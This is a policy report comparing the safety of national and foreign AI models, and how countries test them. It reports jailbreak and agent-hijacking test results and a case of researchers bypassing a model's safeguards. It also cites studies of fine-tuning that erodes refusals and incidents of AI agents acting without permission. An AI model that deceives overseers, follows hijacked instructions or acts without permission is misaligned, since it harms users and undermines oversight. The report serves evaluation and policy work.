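The index does not cover the developers that Russia, South Korea, India or the Gulf states promote. The South Korean government's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 domestic and foreign models by August 2026, all after release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), so no Korean national model had gone through the kind of pre-release government test that Claude and GPT-5.5 had.

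### How the models score on the same tests

The Future of Life Institute also collected results from public safety tests, which compare the models more directly. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests of whether a model gives harmful or biased answers or refuses harmless requests, and the best score is 1. The other three columns come from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and lower scores are better. They measure how easily attackers can get an AI agent to disobey its instructions, how often a model lies under pressure, and how far its stated confidence differs from its accuracy on very hard questions.

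| Model, spring 2026 | HELM Safety | Attacks on agents | Lying under pressure | Misplaced confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 0.97 | 41.5 | 9.9 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (US) | 0.96 | 44.5 | 17.1 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (US) | 0.87 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 50.3 |
| Grok 4.3 (US) | 0.87 | 90.1 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview (China) | 0.98 | no result | 38.5 | 66.3 |
| GLM 5.1 (China) | 0.81 | 75.8 | 15.8 | 58.5 |
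| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 0.80 | 90.9 | 32.6 | 57.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | 0.67 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 80.5 |

A model's country of origin predicts these scores poorly. Qwen has the best HELM score, GLM has a lower rate of lying than Claude, and Grok is about as easy to hijack as DeepSeek. However, American models have the four best scores for confidence.

Mistral has the worst score in every column, tied with DeepSeek on attacks. On AIR-Bench, another Stanford test, which checks whether models refuse requests that regulations and company policies prohibit, Mistral scored 0.40, against 0.86 for Claude and Qwen and 0.94 for GLM. Mistral's low HELM score is partly due to its 0.14 on a single test of social bias. Without that test, Mistral would average 0.81 and overtake GLM, which would fall to 0.77 because it does poorly on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Gemini's average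 already appears to exclude the bias test, since its listed score on that test is zero.

These scores mainly reflect how models respond to test prompts that their developers may have seen when training them. Two American models graded four of the five HELM tests. The tests do not measure whether a model summarises a patient's notes correctly. Developers have since replaced several of the model versions tested.

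### The American government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department, published the best-known direct comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

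CAISI also tested whether agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, would follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a message or web page. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to do so as those built on leading American models. In these simulated tests, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

CAISI had an interest in the outcome. The president had directed it in his AI plan to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, whose department promotes American AI abroad, presented the results as showing that reliance on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But other tests also found DeepSeek less resistant to attacks than American models. On Stanford's jailbreak test, the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.68, against 0.94 for Claude and 0.99 for GPT-5.5. Qwen also scored 0.99, so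 not all Chinese models share this weakness. The Center for AI Safety found a smaller gap on agent attacks than CAISI did, about two to one, although it tested newer models and used different attacks.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek again in April and put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The report covers only ability and cost and does not repeat the jailbreak or hijacking tests, so it does not show whether DeepSeek had fixed the problems.

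Other CAISI work shows that a model's behaviour can depend on the language of the prompt. In November 2025, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about politically sensitive subjects. The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of this bias.

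Britain's AI Security Institute, which has less of a stake in selling American models, joined CAISI for the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, did not stop it from attempting to write attacks on software or break into networks. They had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the assessment compares how well the models can hack but not how often they refuse.

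### What further training does to safeguards

Many national models are built on another developer's open-weight model, so it matters whether the added training damages the original safeguards. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models released around 2024. It wrapped each of ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime and self-harm, in 75 jailbreak prompts, for 750 attempts per model.

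The safeguards on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 failed in 15.6% of attempts to get past them, or 117 times. Safeguards failed two to three times as often on two models built from it: Typhoon, from the Thai financial group SCBX, and a Nordic version from the research centre AI Sweden. Among models from smaller companies with mainly domestic users, the failure rate ranged from 32.2% to 73.6%.

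The two derivatives did not gain local knowledge in exchange. Typhoon answered 45.8% of Thai exam questions correctly and plain Llama 47.1%. The Nordic model answered 61.4% of questions about Norway correctly and Llama 62.4%. Typhoon did write much better Thai. Native speakers rated its fluency at 3 out of 5 and Llama's at 1, though Chae and colleagues had only 15 raters for six languages. A Thai user who could not understand Llama's answers would still have had reason to switch.

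The evidence is limited because Chae and colleagues used one method of attack on small models that are now old, and they tested no Russian, Indian or Gulf model. Their comparison also does not show how the safeguards were lost. Further training can erode them, but a developer can also start from the raw version of a model, which its maker has not yet trained to refuse anything, so the derivative has no safeguards unless its developer adds them.

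Other experiments show that further training alone can cause the damage. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca, a benign collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to about 16%. Adding examples of refusals to the training data reduced the damage but did not remove it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. Few national developers would train on deliberately flawed data, but the result shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on unrelated ones.

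Together, these studies make it likely that a quickly built derivative has weaker safeguards than the model it started from, but they cannot show that a particular derivative does. For instance, none of them tested the Qwen derivatives that Russian companies sell. A developer can also restore much of the lost safeguards by repeating the safety training.

### How Korean models do on Korean tests

South Korea has published more comparisons of this kind than most countries, and its own models usually score higher. In December 2025 the science ministry released its first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Edaily reports that the foreign models were similar in size to Kanana. Both dated from 2024,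 and a Korean user would not have picked either over ChatGPT.

Kakao made a similar claim in August 2026 for two very small models in its Kanana-2 series. Both scored 0.70 on a Korean safety test, while Google's Gemma models scored 0.66 and 0.68 and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.58 and 0.62, according to Open Source For You's *Kanana-2 Outscores Gemma And Qwen On AI Safety*. Kakao helped build the test, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*, so its 0.02 lead over the better Gemma model is weak evidence that its models are safer.

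Wizwand's leaderboard *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)* lists January 2026 results for a Korean safety test that LG itself appears to have designed. LG's K-EXAONE scored 96.1 out of 100, compared with 92.5 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, 73.0 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 66.2 for a large Qwen model. K-EXAONE and gpt-oss-120b tied on social safety. The largest gap between them was on Korean sensitivities, where K-EXAONE scored 94.3 and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3.

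LG's previous model, EXAONE 4.0, scored 58.0, lower than any of the foreign models listed. LG was a Korean company training on Korean text both times, so its nationality cannot explain the newer model's 38-point improvement. More safety training, possibly aimed at this kind of test, is a likely cause, though the older model was also much smaller.

Upstage, another finalist in the national contest, ran a blind comparison of its Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Solar's widest leads were on alignment, honesty and safety, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Upstage explains that the right answers in these areas depend on Korean norms, such as which view of a disputed Korean issue the model should take. The lead may therefore partly measure agreement with Korean opinion, which is useful to Korean customers but is different from refusing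 to help criminals.

Local tests can also check for harms that foreign ones leave out. Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute* reports that the phone company KT has written 14,135 test items on Korean subjects and used them on 12 models. The subjects include rental scams in which landlords or fake agents take a tenant's deposit.

### When the foreign model is the less safe one

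Developers do most of their safety training in English, and it carries over imperfectly to other languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying each request in several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to cooperate with 79%, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have since improved on this, so those figures are out of date.

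Later evidence suggests a smaller gap. MLex's *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks* reported that the safety institutes of Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea took part in a joint test of Google and Mistral models. In the June 2025 results, which covered ten languages, safeguards were slightly weaker on average outside English, and resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. In a separate exercise, Singapore had people from nine Asian countries try to draw biased answers from four models, including Claude and Singapore's own SEA-LION. About 70% of the successful attempts were in regional languages, but that share depends on how many attempts people made in each language, so it is not a failure rate.

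Leading foreign models often answer questions about a country more accurately than its own models do. In tests by Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o got 87.6% of the questions on Korea right and Naver's HyperCLOVA X got 71.7%. On Thai questions, GPT-4o beat Typhoon by 27 points. Of the models tested, only Alibaba's Qwen2 beat GPT-4o on questions about its own home country. But a model that answers questions about a country's history and customs correctly may still fail to recognise a local slur or scam.

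A country can address local harms without replacing a foreign model. Singapore's government technology agency trained a small filter, LionGuard, on Singlish, the local form of English. In the agency's own tests, LionGuard caught harmful Singlish better than widely used foreign moderation services. A ministry can run such a filter in front of Claude or Qwen, so local harms are a good reason to pay for local filters and tests but a weak reason to exclude foreign models.

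Excluding a model improves safety most clearly when the excluded model has weak safeguards and a better one is easy to get. The bans on DeepSeek in American government offices fit this description, since agencies could get the leading American models for almost nothing. But the gain depends on the replacement, so an agency that moved from DeepSeek to Grok would have gained almost no resistance to attacks on AI agents, judging by the spring 2026 scores.

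The effect of China's rules depends on the replacement model. A Chinese user who cannot get GPT-5.5 might turn to Qwen, which scores no lower on HELM Safety, or to DeepSeek, which does score lower. Either user may encounter more censorship. The effect of switching to Russia's approved models is unknown because neither the Future of Life Institute nor Chae and colleagues tested GigaChat or Yandex's models.

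### Wrong answers

A weaker model is usually wrong more often, but the difference depends on the task. CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were roughly 13 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, averaged over its benchmarks. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek would solve it about 7% of the time. Most of that gap comes from long or unfamiliar work. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44% on rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 96% and 90% on graduate-level science questions.

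The difference between four and ten errors in a hundred still matters if nobody checks the answers. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, made 13, so a hospital that loses access to a cheap foreign model may lose no accuracy by moving to a strong local one. Overconfidence makes errors harder to catch, and the Chinese and French models in the table are more overconfident than the American ones.

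Most national models outside the United States and China are further behind the frontier than DeepSeek. Money Today (2026) reported that the gap between Korea's project models and the global frontier was widening in August 2026. When a rule removes a frontier model, the replacement is therefore usually less accurate. The loss is small for simple questions and larger for complex work. The replacement can be more accurate where the foreign model writes the local language badly, as Llama 3 did in Thai.

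### Security of the service

For agents, the risk of hijacking usually rises when users move from Claude or GPT-5.5 to the alternatives tested so far. DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok all score around 90 on the agent test. A ministry that lets a model read incoming email and act on it would face the largest increase. The difference matters less for a chatbot that only answers questions, because a hidden instruction can do much less harm through it.

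Defenders use models to look for flaws in a country's other systems, so the security of those systems also depends on which models are available. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers in early 2026. If a rule keeps a country's banks from using models like Mythos, attackers abroad may still use them to search the banks' software for flaws the banks have missed.

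### Misuse

How dangerous a model is in criminal hands depends on its safeguards as well as its ability. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven.

Suppose the closed models' safeguards, once switched on, let through 8% of attempts, the share of malicious requests that the American models answered in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test. Attempts with the closed models would then succeed about 5% of the time (0.08 × 65%), compared with 10% for K3, whose safeguards stopped nothing. K3 would be more useful to an attacker despite being the weaker model. The closed models would be safer only if their safeguards blocked more than about 85% of attempts. The 8% comes from a different test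 of older models, and a persistent attacker can try many times, so the example shows only how capability and safeguards combine.

Ability matters more for harder attacks. The strongest models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while K3 did so in none. If 8% of attempts got through, the strongest models would still succeed about 4% of the time. Moving users to a weaker model therefore reduces the risk of the most sophisticated attacks but may increase the risk of simple ones.

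A national rule changes little for serious criminals, who can still download open-weight models. It mainly affects people who misuse whatever assistant is available, such as a teenager asking about drugs or self-harm. The replacement's safeguards matter a good deal for these users, and a poorly trained derivative probably protects them less well.

### Loss of control

Replacing a frontier model with a weaker one most likely lowers the risk that people lose control of an AI system, since a less capable system is less able to deceive its overseers or act against them. The reduction is probably small, because the frontier models keep running elsewhere and a model that escaped control in one country could affect others.

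Developers can also lose control of less capable models in minor ways. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that an Alibaba agent had acted without permission, though they thought the company had handled the incident properly. National developers are also trying to reach the frontier. The institute found that American companies had tested their flagship models for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, but it found no such tests for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. If a national programme reaches the frontier without adding those tests, the rule that protected it will have raised the risk of losing control of a model.

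## Do localization rules build independent capacity to test AI?

Supporters of localization argue that a country learns to judge AI by making its own. Engineers who have trained a model know how models go wrong, and a regulator can order a local developer to hand over its records. A country that only buys from abroad may have to trust what the seller reports about its own product. A mandate has this capacity effect only if it produced testers or access the country would otherwise have lacked.

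The closest precedent is in British telecoms. For a decade, Britain inspected network equipment from Huawei, a foreign supplier, while British operators kept buying it.

### How Britain inspected Huawei's equipment

BT, Britain's biggest telecoms company, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers about it until 2006, according to *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, a 2013 report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Other operators then bought from Huawei too. The government persuaded the company to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its engineers looked for weaknesses in products that British networks used or planned to use.

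Huawei paid the whole cost and employed the staff, who in January 2013 were 22 people, all British and security-cleared. The director was a former deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He controlled the budget and hiring, and nobody in China decided his engineers' pay or promotion. The committee still thought Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the inspectors.

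The UK government kept the centre's staff as Huawei employees. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) explains that employees could see all of Huawei's products and code and talk to its designers, while the non-disclosure agreements Huawei had signed with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders. Rather than move the staff out, the government tightened supervision. From 2014 GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired a board that oversaw the centre, with a Huawei executive as his deputy. GCHQ led the selection of senior staff, and the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

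Huawei did not start releasing the complete code until March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened. Operators could choose whether to use the centre, and in 2013 only three of the five that bought from Huawei did.

### What the inspectors found

The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the inspectors learned more. In 2017 its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". A year later its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* offered only "limited assurance" of this.

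The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* explains the lower rating. The centre evaluated 42 products in 2019 and ended the year with 39 staff. It reported far more flaws than in 2018, including default passwords and basic memory errors in software that anyone on the network could reach. The government attributed the rise to better inspection and a few badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse. One set of flaws in broadband equipment forced operators to take emergency measures, and Huawei's repair introduced another serious problem.

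Limited assurance meant the inspectors could find faults and get them fixed but had no evidence that Huawei had changed how it wrote software, so the next version would probably have similar faults. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that directed the work, blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

Huawei and the British network operators made real but slow repairs. Many circuit boards in the networks ran an old operating system that was going out of mainstream support. Huawei and the operators updated or replaced 17% of these boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life and 25% remained. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in software quality during 2020.

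### What inspection could not settle

GCHQ told the parliamentary committee that telecoms equipment contained more than a million lines of code, and that nobody could check it all and be sure of having found everything. Huawei supplied four operators with five versions of its 5G base station, which added to the work. The inspectors also had to prove that the program running in a network was built from the code they had read. By the end of 2019 they had done this for eight product builds.

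An inspector often can't tell a deliberate weakness from a careless one. The committee pointed out that better engineering at Huawei would not protect Britain from planted flaws.

The inspectors also had no influence over other governments. In May 2020 the United States tightened its export rules so much that Huawei could no longer send some equipment and designs to its own centre. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that November to get around this. The bigger problem was that Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts or tools, and the NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment might be impossible. It advised operators to stop buying certain products. In 2022 the UK government ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei from public 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Britain had already planned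 to limit Huawei's role, but the American rules, not the inspectors' findings, led to the wider exclusion.

Excluding Huawei also made some of Britain's knowledge less useful. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Britain may have scrutinised Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's. Operators that replaced it therefore probably bought equipment whose faults British inspectors knew less about.

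The arrangement needed constant attention to stay independent. In 2020 Huawei was late with six of the nine hardware deliveries that the inspectors had requested. The document that gave the director his powers expired in December, before Huawei had issued a new one. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine. The board objected to this but still judged the centre independent overall. Nearly two years after the 2021 report, no new report had appeared, and it was unclear whether anyone was still writing them, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

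Britain localized the testing of Huawei's products while still importing them, so a country can learn to audit an import without excluding it first. Huawei had a reason to cooperate because a good record in Britain would help it sell to other governments. A small country may have less to offer a supplier.

AI is harder to inspect than Huawei's products. Testers can't read a model's weights line by line as engineers read code, so they mostly have to question the model and watch what it does. An AI developer may also replace its best model several times in two years, the longest the Huawei centre aimed to go between examinations of each relevant product.

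### Testing by agreement

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test models that companies agree to share, often before release. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of government supercomputers. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

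The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. After about six hours of work, its staff got what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips. They pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back, but the institute cannot order a company to do anything. The Star reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained, although the institute describes its access to companies' development methods as privileged. The institute also keeps much of its research private.

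Testing AI can create risks. In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute published an incident report about an AI agent that acted without permission during a routine hacking test. It later described new security measures for its tests and the work that remained. A new institute that copied the tests without a secure environment could cause the kind of accident it was trying to prevent.

CAISI, the American equivalent, will receive about $10 million this year, roughly a ninth of what the British institute gets. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models, and that developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards so it can measure what a model can do. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.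 CAISI also had to renegotiate its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives, so this access can change with the government.

Neither institute depends on a rule that excludes foreign models. The British one mainly tests American models, and its work is valuable because it has access to them. The weakness of relying on agreements with companies is that the companies choose their partners. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, but none of them could test Mythos in April.

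### Russia's laboratories and China's registration

Russia plans to tie testing to localization. A model will need an assessment before it can gain the "sovereign" or "national" status that may open restricted sectors to it. Under a scheme that the newspaper Vedomosti described in August 2026, developers would disclose a model's architecture and its filtering mechanisms. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that accredited laboratories would then question the model and try to bypass its safeguards. The digital ministry drafted the scheme with the FSB, the domestic security service, and FSTEC, which handles technical security and export control.

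Under the draft rules, these laboratories could see more of a model's design than a foreign customer normally does, and their attempts to break safeguards would resemble the British institute's work. They would also test whether answers conform to the traditional values that the law requires. Officials would write the benchmark for this with the industry, so the developers who help would know what to train for. A model could score well on values and still give dangerous medical advice, and the ministry has not explained how it would weigh one against the other. The laboratories' budget and staff numbers do not appear to be public, and there are no results yet because the rules are still drafts.

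China's compulsory tests have a longer record. A provider may run the registration test itself or hire an outside body, and the internet regulator's local offices then put questions to the model. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others in batches, with many questions on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one company said its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their scores, so a hospital choosing between two registered models can't see which did better.

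Registration has probably taught many Chinese companies to run a basic safety test. However, the test mainly covers what the regulator wants to suppress, and it has the same blind spot as the local-only auditor in the worked example. China's wider testing has come from outside registration. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of hacking, biological risks and deception that included American models.

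### Audits that apply whatever a model's origin

From January 2028, Illinois will require every frontier-model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, domestic or foreign, to hire an independent auditor each year. The law covers any such developer whose models are available in the state, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DeepSeek would have the same duty as OpenAI if it met the revenue threshold.

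The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer may impose security and confidentiality conditions. According to an overview of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be made public within 30 days.

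The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their accountants. The audit checks whether the developer followed the safety framework that the law requires it to write, so an auditor might confirm that a company had kept every promise in an undemanding plan without testing the model. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company that just meets the threshold, those fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue.

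The revenue threshold could exempt some national models from the audit. A start-up that retrained Qwen and sold the result to hospitals would not be audited, although the available tests suggest that such derivatives often have weaker safeguards. The EU's AI Act also applies wherever the developer is based. It lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

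Illinois could still create a profession of AI auditors. Most of its law takes effect in January 2027, but audits begin a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this gives the field about a year and a half from signing to build expertise. Demand for auditors would come from a legal duty on every large developer, without any model having to leave the market.

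| Arrangement | Staff or money | What testers can see | Who controls the testers | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre, from 2010 | 39 staff in 2020; Huawei paid | Source code, equipment, fault records | Government-chaired board; Huawei as employer | Detailed yearly reports until 2021 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 100+ technical staff; £66 million a year | Models before and after release; little about training | Government, without regulatory power | Selected results |
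| CAISI | About $10 million in 2026 | Some unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | US Commerce Department | Some assessments |
| Russian laboratories, planned | No public figure | Architecture and filters, under the August scheme | State accredits them and decides | Nothing yet |
| Chinese registration | No public figure | Provider's test results; answers to officials' questions | Internet regulator | Names of services, no scores |
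| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developer pays | All materials reasonably necessary | Private auditor the developer hires | Summary and redacted report |

### Korea, India and Singapore

Given the dates, localization rules probably did not create the Korean or Singaporean institute. In May 2024, Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that it had founded in 2022 with S$50 million to work on trustworthy technology. Singapore does not require anyone to use Singaporean models. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, six months after hosting an international summit on AI safety. It placed the institute inside a government electronics research institute, with a planned staff of about 30. South Korea's national model contest did not begin until 2025.

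On 30 January 2025, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced both a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models and a national safety institute that would work through a network of universities. Both belong to the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion). Its safe and trusted AI component received about 20 crore rupees ($2.5 million), or 0.2%. The desire for Indian models may have helped the institute get started, but very little of the money went to testing.

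The best example of shared testing is a joint exercise in ten languages, published in June 2025, that tested one Google model and one Mistral model. Telugu was one of the languages, but India's institute was too new to be a founding member of the network that organised the work. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts, compared automated grading with the judgement of people who knew the language, and found that the automated graders still needed human checking.

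Both models were open-weight, so the institutes could run them without asking permission. Each country contributed people who could recognise a harmful answer in Korean or Malay, for example, a skill a country can develop without its own model. Joint testing also suits small countries, because each covers one language and learns from the results in all ten.

Localization has not yet given testers much extra access to models either. By August 2026, South Korea's institute had not tested any model before release. The government was lending scarce processors to the national teams, so it could have made early access for its own testers a condition of the loan.

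### Testing a national champion

A government that has invested money and prestige in a national model may not want its own testers to find that the model is dangerous. This conflict is clearest in Russia, where the leading candidate for sovereign status comes from state-controlled Sber and state bodies will decide whether it passes. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that the four companies leading Russian development all depend on state licences and contracts, so none is well placed to dispute a verdict in public. In South Korea, the science ministry that runs the national model contest also published the first safety evaluation of a Korean model, in which the Korean model came out ahead.

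Governments can favour companies they don't own. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated too much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. The spill record of Nigeria's state oil company also suggests government favouritism.

American AI testing has a similar conflict that extends beyond its comparisons with Chinese models. CAISI's listed tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign buyer would benefit from checking CAISI's results against those of the British institute.

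The incentive was the opposite at the Huawei centre, because the British government had no stake in the company's success and some reason to be suspicious of it. That helps explain how inspectors on Huawei's payroll could publish severe findings about it year after year. The same structure might work badly for a national champion, because the officials on the board would want the company to do well.

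Governments can reduce the conflict by separating the two jobs, as Norway did when it kept its petroleum regulator apart from the state oil company. They can also address testers' own conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the British institute, which he chairs. The Star reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

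### Whether building models trains auditors

Supporters of national champions reply, with some justification, that a country without developers has nobody who knows what to look for. The British institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. The outside experts in the Korean dispute over Upstage's model had to read training records, which is easier for people who have trained a model. In aviation, Europe and Canada, which both build airliners, ran their own flight tests before letting the 737 MAX back into service.

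None of these countries had to exclude foreign products to learn to test them. Europe and Canada kept buying Boeing aircraft, and many of the British institute's staff gained their skills at American-owned companies. Britain no longer had a major telecoms equipment maker of its own when the Huawei centre opened. BT had passed over Marconi, the last large one, when it chose its suppliers in 2005, and the Swedish company Ericsson bought most of Marconi. The centre recruited former government staff, industry experts and recent graduates, and the NCSC came to regard its analysts as world-class.

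How much people learn from building a model also depends on what they build. A company that trains a model from random weights has to choose data, watch for faults over weeks and decide when to stop. A company that retrains Qwen for a few days does little of this. Russia's sovereign status requires training from random weights, so it might produce more people able to audit training, though probably only at the one or two companies that can afford it.

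A national AI programme may take auditors away before it trains any, because developers and testers hire from the same small group of people. The 2013 review of the Huawei centre found a shortage of qualified candidates in Britain, and six of the centre's roughly 40 staff resigned in 2019. Most staff at the British AI institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. A country that subsidises a race to build a frontier model drives up these people's salaries, while its testing institute usually has to pay civil service rates.

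## Does having local models protect a country when foreign ones are cut off or fail?

One safety argument for localization that doesn't depend on testing is that nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs at home. A hospital or bank security team that relies on one foreign model must stop or improvise when access ends. Staff may also do manual work less well than they did before they had AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

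### The June 2026 export control

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to cyber-defenders in its Project Glasswing, which had about 150 member organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

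Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, kept working.

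The Commerce Department's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Another explanation concerns Glasswing, whose new members included a South Korean telecoms company suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

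On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still discussing access for partners abroad with the government, so foreign cyber-defenders may have waited longer. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models.

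The direct harm was probably small, because few organisations could have become dependent on a model in three days and the older models still worked. However, a government had cut off its allies without warning, and could do so again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5, so even an American agency could not rely on access to an American model.

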